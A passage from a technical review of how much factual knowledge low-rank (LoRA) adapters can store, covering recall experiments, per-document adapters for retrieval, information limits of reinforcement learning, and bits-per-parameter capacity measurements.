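| 10 | 1.0 | 2.1% | 24.5% | 61.5% | 30.5% |
| 50 | 1.0 | 6.0% | 14.8% | 66.0% | 30.6% |
| 100 | 0.98 | 6.7% | 17.2% | 66.3% | 30.4% |
| 500 | 1.0 | 9.6% | 19.5% | 64.9% | 29.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.98 | 22.2% | 23.5% | 57.9% | 29.4% |
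| 3,000, each with 1 known fact | 0.92 | 22.9% | 20.2% | 62.3% | 25.7% |
| 3,000, each with 10 known facts | 0.48 | 16.3% | 14.9% | 55.4% | 26.3% |
| 3,000, each with 10 paraphrases | 0.99 | 21.3% | 25.3% | 44.1% | 30.5% |

The adapter learned all 500 facts and nearly all of the 3,000, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that low-rank adapters learn only format. Recall fell to 0.48 when each new fact came with ten known ones, more likely because the adapter had too few chances to learn each new answer than because it ran out of capacity. It had ten chances per answer in that case, compared with 110 when each new fact came with ten paraphrases instead. Recall with paraphrases was 0.99, although the number of training examples was the same. Pletenev and colleagues also think that the known facts slowed learning rather than preventing it. Tan and colleagues measured a capacity of roughly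 two bits per parameter for rank-1 adapters on another model. At that rate, this adapter would have room for more than 1,000 bits per fact.

Recall is a narrow measure here because the researchers tested the model on the same questions they had used in training. They added four solved examples before each question, which they had not done in training, but the test does not show whether the model could answer a differently worded question.

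The positive shifts are weaker evidence of new knowledge than they seem. If the percentages refer to all the questions, the 3,000 trained facts could account for about 14 points of the 22.2% shift. Changes in format also contributed. The original model declined to answer 3,189 times, for example by replying that it couldn't find any information. After training on one fact, it declined 758 times, and after training on ten, it never declined. In a smaller experiment with Mistral-7B, training on one new fact and one paraphrase produced a positive shift of 15.9%. One fact cannot supply the answers to thousands of other questions, so the adapter must have mostly changed how the model used what it already knew.

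The negative shifts also have several causes. After training on ten facts with nothing added, the model gave the answer "Alençon" 9,393 times. Some other losses are only changes in the level of detail. For example, the model gave the cinematographer Amir Mokri's birthplace as Iran before training and as Tehran afterwards. Others are mistakes, such as changing the canton of the Swiss municipality of Gachnang from Thurgau to Aargau.

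Negative shifts outweighed positive ones in most runs. The two runs that mixed known facts with 3,000 new ones were exceptions, but they also had the lowest TruthfulQA scores in the table. Adding paraphrases helped recall, but the run with ten paraphrases for each of 3,000 facts had the lowest MMLU score. Storing facts this way clearly had side effects, but Pletenev and colleagues did not run full fine-tuning on the same facts, so it is uncertain whether low rank was responsible.

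### One adapter per document

Some researchers divide knowledge among many adapters and load only the relevant ones. The usual alternative is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system finds documents related to a question and adds them to the prompt. Su, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation*, replaced each document with a rank-2 adapter on the MLP layers. The system works as follows:

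1. Before any questions arrive, a language model rewrites each document once and generates three question-and-answer pairs about it.
2. The researchers train a separate adapter on each document's rewritten text and questions, in a single pass.
3. When a user asks a question, a keyword search finds the three most relevant documents.
4. The system adds their adapters together, applies the sum to the model and answers without putting the documents in the prompt.

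The table gives results for Llama-3-8B on four sets of questions, several of which require combining facts. The scores are F1 scores, which give partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one. For the warm-up, Su and colleagues trained an adapter on 600 questions and answers from the benchmarks' training data, then used it as the starting point for every document's adapter.

| Benchmark | Documents in prompt | Adapters | Adapters and documents | Adapters with warm-up |
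|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.337 | 0.393 | 0.426 | 0.420 |
| HotpotQA | 0.228 | 0.356 | 0.456 | 0.450 |
| PopQA | 0.161 | 0.241 | 0.306 | 0.295 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 0.355 | 0.454 | 0.473 | 0.559 |

The adapters beat ordinary RAG on all four benchmarks with this model, but not on all four with a one-billion-parameter Llama. Putting the rewritten text and generated questions in the prompt did not produce the same gains, so the extra text alone does not explain them. But the warm-up results suggest that format explains part of them. The 600 warm-up questions were separate from the test questions, so they probably helped mainly by teaching the model how to answer questions of this kind. Each document's adapter also trained on short answers, so it could have improved the F1 score partly by making the model more concise.

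*Decoupling Knowledge and Task Subspaces for Composable Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes separating document knowledge from task behaviour. The method first trains a shared adapter for the task, then freezes it while training a knowledge adapter for each document. When several documents are relevant, the system adds up their knowledge adapters but applies the task adapter only once.

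Fleshman and Van Durme (2025), in *LoRA-Augmented Generation (LAG) for Knowledge-Intensive Language Tasks*, also use separate adapters for knowledge and tasks. They trained one rank-6 adapter for each of 1,000 Wikipedia articles, on the MLP layers of a three-billion-parameter Llama model. They also trained rank-8 adapters on the attention layers for five tasks, such as fact checking and question answering, using examples that did not draw on those articles. At each layer and token, LAG picks the knowledge adapter and the task adapter that respond most strongly to the hidden state, without needing the original articles.

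Fleshman and Van Durme scored each system as a percentage of what the model achieved with the correct adapters chosen for it. The unadapted model averaged 59.5%, RAG 72.0% and LAG 92.1%, but LAG used task adapters and RAG on its own did not. With only knowledge adapters, chosen by keyword search, the average was 62.6%, so most of LAG's advantage may have come from learning the tasks. When the task was to fill in missing facts about a subject, the knowledge adapters raised the score from 39.4% to 50.9%, while putting the article in the prompt raised it to 79.9%. The best average, 95.0%, came from combining retrieved articles with task adapters.

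In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined when it helps to divide knowledge in this way. They used a directory of invented names and phone numbers, which the base model could not have known. With the same total number of parameters, many small adapters recalled more of the directory than one large adapter, as long as the system always loaded the right one. In a test on 15 recent research papers, choosing adapters by text similarity caused enough mistakes to cancel this advantage. Answers also got worse as the number of merged adapters rose from one to five, even when every adapter was relevant.

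Back and colleagues found that a single adapter raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on questions about long stories from 13.1 to 27.1. Giving the model the full text raised it to 33.8, and combining the text with three merged adapters raised it to 38.8. They conclude that adapters work better alongside documents than as a replacement for them.

Storage is another practical problem. Su and colleagues estimate that each document's adapter takes up 4.72 megabytes, far more than the text itself. *Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation using Latent Routing of LoRA Adapters* (2025) describes a system called DyPRAG, which avoids keeping these files by training a network to generate an adapter from a document. But training that network first requires a large set of ordinary adapters.

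### Recall and knowledge

Critics can still object that recalling a trained answer is a weak form of knowing. The recall scores that Pletenev and colleagues report don't measure whether the model can use a fact in any other context.

One reply is that recall alone settles the original disagreement. The base model never gave these answers when prompted repeatedly, and its weights did not change, so the adapter must have supplied the missing information. Some uses, such as looking up a price, also need only recall.

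Supporters can also point out that a low-rank change need not tie a fact to one string of words. Meng and colleagues designed their test of false statements to distinguish robust storage from "the superficial regurgitation of target words", and ROME's rank-one edits usually survived rewording. After the edit about Pierre Curie, the model described him working with the physician Joseph Lister and credited him with the first vaccine. It still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy and astrophysics.

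On this view, shallow recall is largely a problem with the training data. Su and colleagues cite work by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who found that a model can memorise a document and still fail to answer questions about it, and that training on rewritten versions and questions helps. Back and colleagues found something similar with adapters. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on research papers and had another model grade its answers to questions about the papers, including questions that required inference. The average grade was 3.2 after training on the original text and 6.8 after adding summaries, rewritten versions and generated questions.

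These replies make a good case that adapters can store more than fixed strings, but the stored facts can still be limited. ROME's edits work in only one direction, so teaching a model that Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple does not teach it that the CEO of Apple is Tim Cook. Meng and colleagues also warn that an edited model will fill in plausible details with no basis in evidence. Curie's work with Lister was one such detail, because the edit had supplied only the word "medicine".

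## The view that the training signal decides what an adapter learns

Pletenev and colleagues taught a rank-1 adapter nearly 3,000 new facts, while Ghosh and colleagues found that rank-8 adapters mostly learned how to begin a response. Rank cannot explain this difference, because the lower-rank adapter stored the facts. Some researchers explain it by the training signal, meaning the data and the objective together. They argue that an adapter can store a fact only if training supplies the information in that fact, and that many kinds of training supply very little information.

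### Bits per example

The best-known version of the argument comes from Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025 with John Schulman as its named author. It compares supervised fine-tuning, in which a model trains on written-out answers, with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a grader scores them. In the common "policy gradient" form of reinforcement learning, each attempt changes the weights by

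G = S × Adv

S is the change in the weights that would make the attempt more probable. Adv, the advantage, is a single number for how much better the attempt scored than expected. S depends only on the model and its attempt, so any information in the update about what the grader rewards must come through Adv. The amount of that information therefore cannot exceed the entropy of Adv. With a right-or-wrong reward, that is at most about one bit per attempt, even if the attempt is thousands of tokens long.

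The limit is easiest to see with a random two-digit code. Reading the code gives all 6.6 bits of information, while a first guess followed by "right" or "wrong" gives only about 0.08 bits on average, because 99 times out of 100 the answer rules out just one code.

Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the run supplied at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about three million parameters, far more than enough to store that information. Supervised text carries much more information per token. A model's total loss on its first pass through a dataset gives an upper bound on the bits needed to memorise it, which is about one bit per token for typical text. If the same rank-1 adapter can hold two bits per parameter, six million tokens could fill it.

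Thinking Machines Lab concludes that an adapter on all layers should match full fine-tuning until the data exceed its capacity, after which it learns more slowly. This prediction is hard to apply precisely because the one-bit-per-token figure includes everything in the text, even quirks of wording that a model doesn't need to learn to do well on new examples, and the lab leaves open how much capacity real supervised tasks require. The one-bit limit on rewards may apply only to policy gradient methods. An algorithm that trained the model to predict its observations could learn much more from each attempt.

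### Planting secrets in the training data

Tan and colleagues tested the argument by training the same adapter both ways. The adapter had rank 4 and 2.2 million parameters and covered all the attention and MLP matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters. Each run made three passes over the same 2,000 prompts. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples several answers to a prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. They sampled eight answers per prompt and gave each a reward of 1 if its first line began with the right answer, and 0 otherwise. If all eight answers are wrong, none scores above the average, so the model learns nothing from the reward on that prompt.

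Most of the prompts were the invented personnel records described earlier. Both methods reached 100% accuracy on new questions that only required copying a field. The secrets planted among the prompts were 18 random two-digit codes in one version of the data and 36 random eight-digit identifiers in another. The table gives the average number of bits stored per secret.

| Type of secret | Times in the dataset | Bits in the secret | Stored by supervised training | Stored by GRPO |
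|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits | 4 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Two digits | 16 or 64 | 6.6 | Nearly all | 0 |
| Eight digits | 1 | 26.4 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Eight digits | 4 | 26.4 | 18.9 | 0 |
| Eight digits | 16 | 26.4 | 23.8 | 0 |

Supervised training stored 92% of the bits in the two-digit secrets and 60% of those in the eight-digit identifiers. The lower figure doesn't show that the adapter was full, because all 36 identifiers together contain only about 950 bits. The average also includes identifiers that appeared once in the dataset and so came up only three times in training, as often as a fact from a single reply did in the training of Ghosh and colleagues' models. An adapter can need many repetitions to store a fact, even when the supervised text contains it in full.

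GRPO never sampled a correct eight-digit identifier, but it had a better chance with the two-digit codes. The base model's codelength for these was 9.1 bits, which corresponds to a probability of roughly one in 550. A code that appeared 64 times gave the model 1,536 attempts, so about three correct guesses were expected. The actual number ranged from zero to ten. The average codelength fell only to 8.9 bits, still above the 6.6-bit threshold for memory. It fell more for codes the model had guessed more often: by 0.48 bits for the one guessed ten times and 0.10 bits for those never guessed. Longer training might have started a cycle in which each correct guess made the next more likely.

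The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because GRPO used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a tenth of the supervised rate, and a penalty for moving away from the base model. Both settings are standard, but they may have slowed the storage of facts. They cannot explain the failure on eight-digit identifiers, since a model gets no reward for an answer it never writes.

### Why reinforcement learning still stores some answers

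GRPO did store information about individual examples when Tan and colleagues trained the adapter on three-digit addition. The base model already solved 77% of new additions. Supervised training raised this to 93.5–96.0% and GRPO to 94.0%, so Tan and colleagues could compare how much each method stored at about the same accuracy.

Supervised training saved 215 more bits on the 2,000 training answers than on 2,000 unseen ones, and GRPO saved 113 more. Some of this gap could exist because one set of additions happened to be easier, so the same gap was measured on control adapters trained on other additions. It was 22 bits for supervised training and 55 for GRPO. Subtracting these leaves about 193 bits specific to the training examples for supervised training and 57 for GRPO. The ratio is only roughly three to one, because the supervised controls varied by 36 bits between runs. Both totals are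 tiny, at less than a tenth of a bit per example.

The one-bit limit does not rule this out. It restricts how much information an update can contain about the grader, but the update also contains S, which depends on every token of the model's own answer. When the model writes "742" and gets a reward, training makes all of "742" more probable. The reward only has to select an answer the model can already produce. In the addition task, the model answered correctly in most of its attempts, so training could reinforce the same answers many times.

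This puts the important boundary close to SliCK's boundary between WeaklyKnown and Unknown facts. Reinforcement learning could plausibly make a model reliable on a fact that it gets right once in 50 attempts, but it has almost no way to teach an answer that the model never gives. But Tan and colleagues studied only two synthetic tasks with one small model, and other rewards could supply more information than whether an answer is right or wrong.

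### Thirteen trained parameters

If a reward supplies so little information, a model trained on rewards might need a much smaller adapter than LoRA allows. Even at rank 1, LoRA has about 2.5 million parameters on Qwen2.5-7B, according to *How Low Can You Go* (2026). Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, developed a variant called TinyLoRA that can have as few as one:

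W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the frozen matrix W and describe its strongest directions. The main experiments use two of these directions. The P matrices are random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which many layers can share.

GRPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K from 76% to 91% with 13 trained parameters (26 bytes), and to 95% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues tried a range of learning rates at each size, so a poorly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain the difference. When they trained the model on harder problems, its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters, 53.2% with 196 and 55.2% with full fine-tuning.

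Their explanation is that a written solution does not show which of its features matter. Supervised training therefore treats the wording and the arithmetic as equally important, and a tiny adapter cannot learn both. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several solutions to each problem. Features that help it reach the right answer tend to appear in the rewarded solutions, so their effects add up over many samples, while the effects of irrelevant differences tend to cancel out.

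How the supervised solutions were written may matter as much as the objective. Morris and colleagues trained on the dataset's answers and acknowledge that the results might change if the model learned from its own outputs. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives some reason to expect this. Its rank-32 adapters on the attention layers learned to imitate models that had already gone through reinforcement learning, and matched their accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks. But those adapters were far larger than 26 bytes, so it is uncertain whether imitation would work at that size.

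The 13-parameter result is also weak evidence that the model learned new mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and training only had to change its style, perhaps by making its solutions longer. They report two GSM8K scores for the same model before this training, 76% and 88.2%, the second taken from an earlier study, so the way researchers prompt the model and mark its answers may account for some of the 15-point gain. Qwen's pre-training data might also have included similar problems, and Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters to do equally well.

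Twenty-six bytes is much more limiting for facts. That is 208 bits, so even a perfect encoding could store at most 31 random two-digit codes.

### Drawing out an ability or teaching one

Better scores alone cannot reveal whether training brought out an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure that can help to separate the two. Excess description length (EDL) estimates how much a model has learned from its training data that also helps with new examples:

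EDL = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ − n × L_test

Here ℓ₁ is the codelength of the first training answer before the model has trained on it, ℓ₂ is the codelength of the second answer after the model has trained on the first, and so on. L_test is the average codelength of unseen answers after training. EDL is therefore the extra codelength needed to encode the training answers while the model was still learning.

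As an example, suppose there are 1,000 training questions, each with 1,024 possible answers. A blind guess has a codelength of 10 bits.

| Situation | Total codelength in training | Final codelength per unseen answer | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has the ability, and one example shows it what to do | 10 bits | 0 bits | 10 bits |
| The model learns gradually, and the codelength falls steadily from 10 bits to 0 | About 5,000 bits | 0 bits | About 5,000 bits |
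| The answers are random | About 10,000 bits | 10 bits | About 0 bits |

When a model already has the abilities a task might need, a training example may only have to show which one to use. Donoway and colleagues point out that "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" could all be correct responses to "What is 2 + 2?" One example shows which kind of response the task requires, and the model can already produce that kind. Teaching a new ability usually takes many more bits of information, because the model has to learn the rule itself.

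Donoway and colleagues' toy model with random answers matters most for facts. An adapter could memorise all 1,000 random answers, storing 10,000 bits, and the EDL would still be about zero because those answers don't help with unseen questions. Many real facts are similar. Learning which band Matthew Barlow belongs to does not help a model name anyone else's band. EDL measures general skills and leaves out the bits that Tan and colleagues count in their secrets, so a low value does not rule out a large store of new facts.

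Donoway and colleagues report that adapters begin to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trained parameter when they draw out an ability, and at more than 1 bit when they teach one. The adapter size a task needs also depends on the total number of bits, so drawing out an ability can take a smaller adapter despite the lower threshold. For example, a task that needs 1,000 bits at 0.1 bits per parameter would take 10,000 parameters, while one that needs a million bits at 1 bit per parameter would take a million. No theory yet explains these thresholds.

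*Bits That Count*, presented at ICML 2026, reports that drawing out an ability a model already has takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it a new one to a comparable level. A few bits from a single example were often enough to unlock much of a model's best performance. The paper also reports that capacity limits based on EDL can predict when LoRA will do worse than full fine-tuning. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half the gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

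Donoway and colleagues describe teaching a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication, before measuring how much information it needed for the target task. This reduced the amount needed by a factor of 10 to 100. So how much an adapter has to learn depends on the model it is attached to as well as the training signal.

### The same data on different base models

David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, studied this dependence by compressing adapters after training. They stored the adapter's values less and less precisely, and eventually removed some of its directions. The behavioural rate is the size of the smallest compressed file that keeps 90% of the adapter's improvement on unseen examples, divided by the number of values in the original adapter. For example, if an adapter reduces a model's loss from 1.0 to 0.6, the compressed version must keep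 the loss at or below 0.64.

When David and colleagues trained adapters on more distinct examples for the same number of steps, the rate, meaning the number of bits per value needed to keep the improvement from training, went up, as one would expect if the adapter were storing more of what the data contained. But the rate also depended on the base model. They trained adapters for seven base models on the same three datasets. A dataset for tagging financial reports had the lowest rate on six of the models, but on Qwen2.5-7B the mathematics dataset had the lowest. The rate for mathematics was 0.41 bits per value on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a closely related model.

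The rate measures what it takes to preserve each model's own improvement, not to reach a fixed score. The specialist mathematics model may have needed more because it already did well and had only detailed corrections left to learn, although David and colleagues do not establish this. They could use a statistic calculated before training to rank datasets by rate on some base models, but not reliably on others.

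These rates are also much higher than one might expect from the 13-parameter result. A rank-16 adapter for Qwen2.5-7B has about 40 million values, so 0.41 bits per value comes to roughly two megabytes, compared with 26 bytes for TinyLoRA. The two figures measure different things, because David and colleagues preserved an improvement in predicting written solutions, while Morris and colleagues only needed correct final answers. A different compression method could also produce a file smaller than two megabytes.

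Another of their experiments shows that a small part of an adapter may be enough to improve scores. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics questions with correct final answers but explanations taken from other problems. Its GSM8K accuracy fell from 77.6% to 23.7%. When they heavily compressed the adapter, accuracy rose to 82.9%, higher than before training. Much of the recovery came from shrinking the update, which weakened the harmful changes more than the useful ones.

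### The rank that format and facts need

A thousand replies in the same format mostly repeat the same information, so the number of bits an adapter needs to learn the format hardly grows with the size of the dataset. Rank 1 is usually more than enough, and the 13-parameter experiment suggests that some changes in how a model answers need far fewer parameters than that. Unrelated facts each add new information, so doubling the number of random identifiers doubles the number of bits, and the adapter eventually needs more parameters to store them.

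Rank may not limit what an adapter can store until the number of facts is very large. At two bits per parameter, a rank-1 adapter with three million parameters could hold about six million bits, enough for some 227,000 eight-digit identifiers. Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to store nearly that many because it seldom repeats each fact often enough, but a few thousand product prices should not require a high rank.

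Long documents use up the adapter's capacity faster than short question-and-answer pairs do. At one bit per token, a 600-token article contains about 600 bits, even if the developer only wants the model to learn one number from it. Ten thousand such articles could fill the adapter.

With a right-or-wrong reward, raising an adapter's rank does not solve the problem of teaching the model new facts. If the model never produces the correct identifier, it gets no reward, whether the adapter's rank is 1 or 256. The developer has to put the identifier in the training text or find another way to get the model to produce it.

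## How much an adapter can hold at a given rank

The estimates so far have assumed that an adapter can store about two bits per trained parameter. Thinking Machines Lab took a similar figure from research on whole models. An adapter might store less per parameter, because its few weights can affect the output only through a frozen network. Tan and colleagues therefore measured the capacity of adapters directly, while other researchers tested how much text or how many phone numbers an adapter can learn at different ranks. Their results seem to conflict on whether each parameter stores more or less as the rank increases.

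### Why random tokens give a clean measurement

When training shortens the codelength of an ordinary sentence, the model may have stored the sentence, or it may just have become better at predicting English. Random text rules out the second explanation. Tan and colleagues made sequences of 64 tokens, choosing each token independently from 2,048 equally likely ones. Each token carries log₂ 2048 = 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704 bits. There is no pattern to learn, and one sequence gives no information about another. If ℓ(x) is the codelength of a training sequence x after fine-tuning, the number of stored bits is

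m(x) = max(0, 704 − ℓ(x))

If the codelength falls to 200 bits, for example, the adapter has stored 504 bits about that sequence. Tan and colleagues added up the stored bits over all the training sequences, repeated this with datasets of different sizes, and took the largest total as the adapter's capacity. As a check, they scored 1,024 random sequences that were not in the training data, and these averaged less than 0.25 stored bits each.

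As with the two-digit codes, the base model starts out worse than random guessing. Qwen2.5-0.5B needed 1,068 bits per random sequence before adapter training, so an adapter had to cut that by 364 bits before any further reduction counted as storage.

### Estimates for whole models

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) measured how much factual information models can store by training them from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with six attributes, such as a birth date and an employer. A value chosen from D equally likely options carries log₂ D bits, so a passport number contains much more information than a gender. Models of many sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

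*How much can language models memorize?*, presented at ICML 2026, used random sequences to estimate that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter for small models that had to memorise random labels. This capacity therefore depends on the material and the training, so a figure from one experiment may not apply to another.

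### Bits per parameter from rank 1 to rank 16

For their main measurements, Tan and colleagues used a model with 2.2 million parameters that they had pretrained on Wikipedia text. Its small size let them train adapters for up to 256,000 steps of 512 sequences each. The adapters in the table cover all the attention and MLP matrices. The last column is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter at the end of training.

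| Training method | Trained parameters | Bits per parameter, 16,000 steps | 64,000 steps | 256,000 steps | Total bits stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 12,288 | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.39 | 29,000 |
| LoRA, rank 3 | 36,864 | 2.42 | 2.76 | 2.99 | 110,000 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 196,608 | 2.91 | 3.20 | 3.40 | 668,000 |
| Full fine-tuning | 2,215,488 | 3.04 | 3.62 | 3.95 | 8,750,000 |

The result for full fine-tuning is close to the earlier estimate for whole models, which suggests that the method works. The rank-16 adapter stored 86% as much per parameter as full fine-tuning. Going from rank 1 to rank 16 multiplied the parameters by 16 and the stored bits by about 23, so total storage grew roughly as r^1.13. Placement also mattered, since adapters on MLP layers stored more than adapters of the same size on attention layers.

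These figures seem close to the most the adapters can hold. After 128,000 steps, the rank-16 adapter had stored 620,000 bits from a dataset containing 1.4 million, and only 653,000 from one containing 5.8 million. Longer training still helped, but less and less. By the end, doubling the number of steps increased the amount stored by 2–4% for the rank-16 adapter and 6–7% for the rank-1 adapter, so training for longer would probably narrow the gap between them.

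The rank-16 adapter was trained on each of its 4,096 sequences about 32,000 times, whereas ordinary fine-tuning may go through a dataset only a few times. The measurements therefore show how much an adapter can hold, not how much it will learn in a typical run.

Tan and colleagues also trained rank-1 adapters on larger models, for up to 16,000 steps of 64 sequences. The adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B, with about 550,000 parameters, stored 98% of the information in 800 sequences, 93% in 1,600 and 54% in 3,200. The last result equals 2.22 bits per parameter, and training four times as long raised it to 2.53. An adapter on Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 2.00 bits per parameter and was still improving. Adapters on three models from the older Pythia family stored only 0.73 to 1.32 bits per parameter, perhaps partly because the two smaller Pythia models had much longer codelengths for random text before the adapters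 were trained.

An adapter given more data than it can hold may store much less than it has room for. When Tan and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-0.5B adapter on 6,400 sequences, its measured storage was zero. The codelength of unseen random sequences fell from 1,068 bits to about 840, so the adapter had learned to assign random tokens higher probability, but no training sequence fell below 704 bits. Longer training might have changed this, and the formula doesn't count partial progress.

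The largest model in these experiments had 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers tested only low ranks on the pretrained Qwen and Pythia models. Applying the figure of 2 bits per parameter to an 8-billion-parameter model is therefore an extrapolation.

### Whether pretraining provides the room

To test whether an adapter can only draw on what a model has already learned, Tan and colleagues attached a rank-16 adapter to a copy of their small model with random weights. If so, the adapter should store very little, because this copy has learned nothing. It stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, compared with 2.80 on the model pretrained on Wikipedia.

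However, the difference came from the scale of the random model's output layer, which prevented it from giving any token a probability above about 2%. A blind guess among 2,048 tokens has a probability of about 0.05%, so the adapter could store at most about half of each token's 11 bits. After the researchers added a single trainable number that multiplied the output scores, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter on the random model and 2.96 on the pretrained one.

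This result is strong evidence against the idea that adapters can only bring out existing knowledge, because the random model had none. Pretraining may still make real facts easier to store, though it can't reduce the number of bits needed to store random tokens. For example, a model that already knows many band names needs fewer bits to learn which one Matthew Barlow belongs to than to learn the name letter by letter.

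### Phone numbers and false statements

Back and colleagues looked at how much an adapter can learn before its answers become unreliable. They used two datasets:

- PhoneBook is their directory of invented names and phone numbers. An answer is correct only if it matches the number exactly.
- CounterFact is the set of false statements that Meng and colleagues used to test ROME. The score measures whether the model has come to prefer the false answer to the true one.

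The experiments used adapters on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, with ranks doubling from 2 to 1,024 and training data ranging from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. Every run lasted 1,500 steps, with eight examples per step.

Higher ranks learned more, although the gains became smaller as the rank increased. At any given rank, performance held up until the dataset reached a certain size and then dropped sharply. To compare adapters of different sizes, Back and colleagues found the largest dataset, T_max, that each could learn while its score stayed above a threshold such as 80% or 90%. They then divided by the number of trained parameters:

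Efficiency = T_max / N_params

Efficiency peaked at a low rank, typically 4, and declined from there.

The amount of information to store is tiny, even though the sharp drops look like adapters running out of room. A PhoneBook entry takes up roughly 27 tokens, so 20,000 tokens contain about 740 phone numbers. Each number is ten random digits, or 33 bits, so the directory holds about 25,000 bits. A rank-2 adapter on all the attention and MLP matrices of Llama-3.1-8B has about 5.2 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it could hold more than 10 million bits, over 400 times what the whole directory needs.

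Too little training is a more likely explanation. The 1,500 steps cover 12,000 examples, so each of the 740 entries appears only about 16 times. In the experiment with planted secrets, supervised training had not quite finished storing eight-digit identifiers even after 48 repetitions.

Repetition cannot be the only factor, because Pletenev and colleagues taught a rank-1 adapter nearly all of 3,000 facts in just ten passes. They used a high learning rate (10⁻³) and marked answers more leniently. The answers were also things like names and places, which a model can partly predict from the question, unlike the digits of an invented phone number.

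Other experiments also suggest that adapters can fail well before they are full. In *User as Engram* (2026), every adapter of rank 8 or above recalled 100 facts within 2,000 steps, but a rank-64 adapter recalled only 38% of 1,000 facts. The paper lists a rank-8 adapter at 1.8 megabytes, so a rank-64 adapter would take up about 14 megabytes, and a lack of space is unlikely to explain the poor recall.

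Learning can also begin suddenly. *MoRA* (2024) introduced a variant of LoRA that makes a higher-rank update with the same number of parameters. This variant memorised pairs of random identifiers in fewer steps than LoRA. The smaller of two MoRA adapters got 15.7% of characters right after 500 steps, 87.4% after 700 and 100% after 900. If training had stopped at 500 steps, this adapter would have appeared to have very little capacity.

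Rank can affect what an adapter learns in practice even when a low-rank adapter has enough capacity. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes fine-tuning a three-billion-parameter model on medical data in which some records appeared ten times. The model memorised almost none of these records at rank 4 and nearly half at rank 1024, although the learning rates were lower at higher ranks. The highest rank did not give the most accurate model.

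### The Parametric Memory Law

Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, looked for a formula that relates memory to rank and the amount of text. They trained adapters on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to reproduce either phone numbers or a passage of up to 10,000 tokens. In some versions of the passage, they replaced some or all of the tokens with random ones. They call the resulting formula the Parametric Memory Law:

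ΔL = C × r^α × ℓ^(−β) + b

ΔL is the reduction in the average loss per token, r is the rank and ℓ is the number of tokens to memorise. C, α, β and b are constants fitted to the results, and the first three are positive. Doubling the rank multiplies the first term by 2^α, and doubling the number of tokens divides it by 2^β. The formula explained more than 98% of the variation in ΔL for each model and type of text. But Xu and colleagues left out runs that ended with an average loss of 0.69 or less, so the formula describes adapters that are still some way from memorising all the text.

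An adapter can also lower the loss without storing more content. Tan and colleagues' overloaded adapter lowered the loss on random sequences but stored no measurable information about them. Part of ΔL may likewise come from an adapter learning what kind of text to expect.

Even a very low average loss does not guarantee that a model can recall the text. In a greedy answer, a correct token with a probability above 0.5 always wins, because no other token can be more probable. Below 0.5, another token may win, and the mistake then becomes part of the context for everything that follows. Suppose an adapter has learned two ten-digit phone numbers:

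| | Probability of the correct digits | Codelength | Greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number A | 0.6 for all ten | 7.4 bits | Correct |
| Number B | 1 for the first nine, 0.1 for the last | 3.3 bits | Wrong, if another last digit has probability 0.9 |

The model always gets number B wrong, even though B has the lower loss. In longer texts, one badly predicted token can have almost no effect on the average loss. Xu and colleagues found many cases where both the average loss and the proportion of tokens the model reproduced correctly were close to zero. The errors often began at the same few positions in the text, and one position accounted for 28% of all failures. Raising the rank did not fix the errors at these positions.

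They therefore developed a training method, MemFT, that concentrates on tokens whose probability is still below 0.5. The table compares it with standard supervised training on phone numbers. The MemFT results are for the more elaborate of its two versions, which also focuses on the text around the first error and introduces the phone numbers gradually. Each figure is the percentage of numbers recalled exactly, averaged over eight directories of different sizes.

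| Rank | Qwen3-8B, standard | Llama-3.1-8B, standard | Llama-3.1-8B, MemFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 18.7% | 34.0% |
| 16 | 84.8% | 37.8% | 70.7% |
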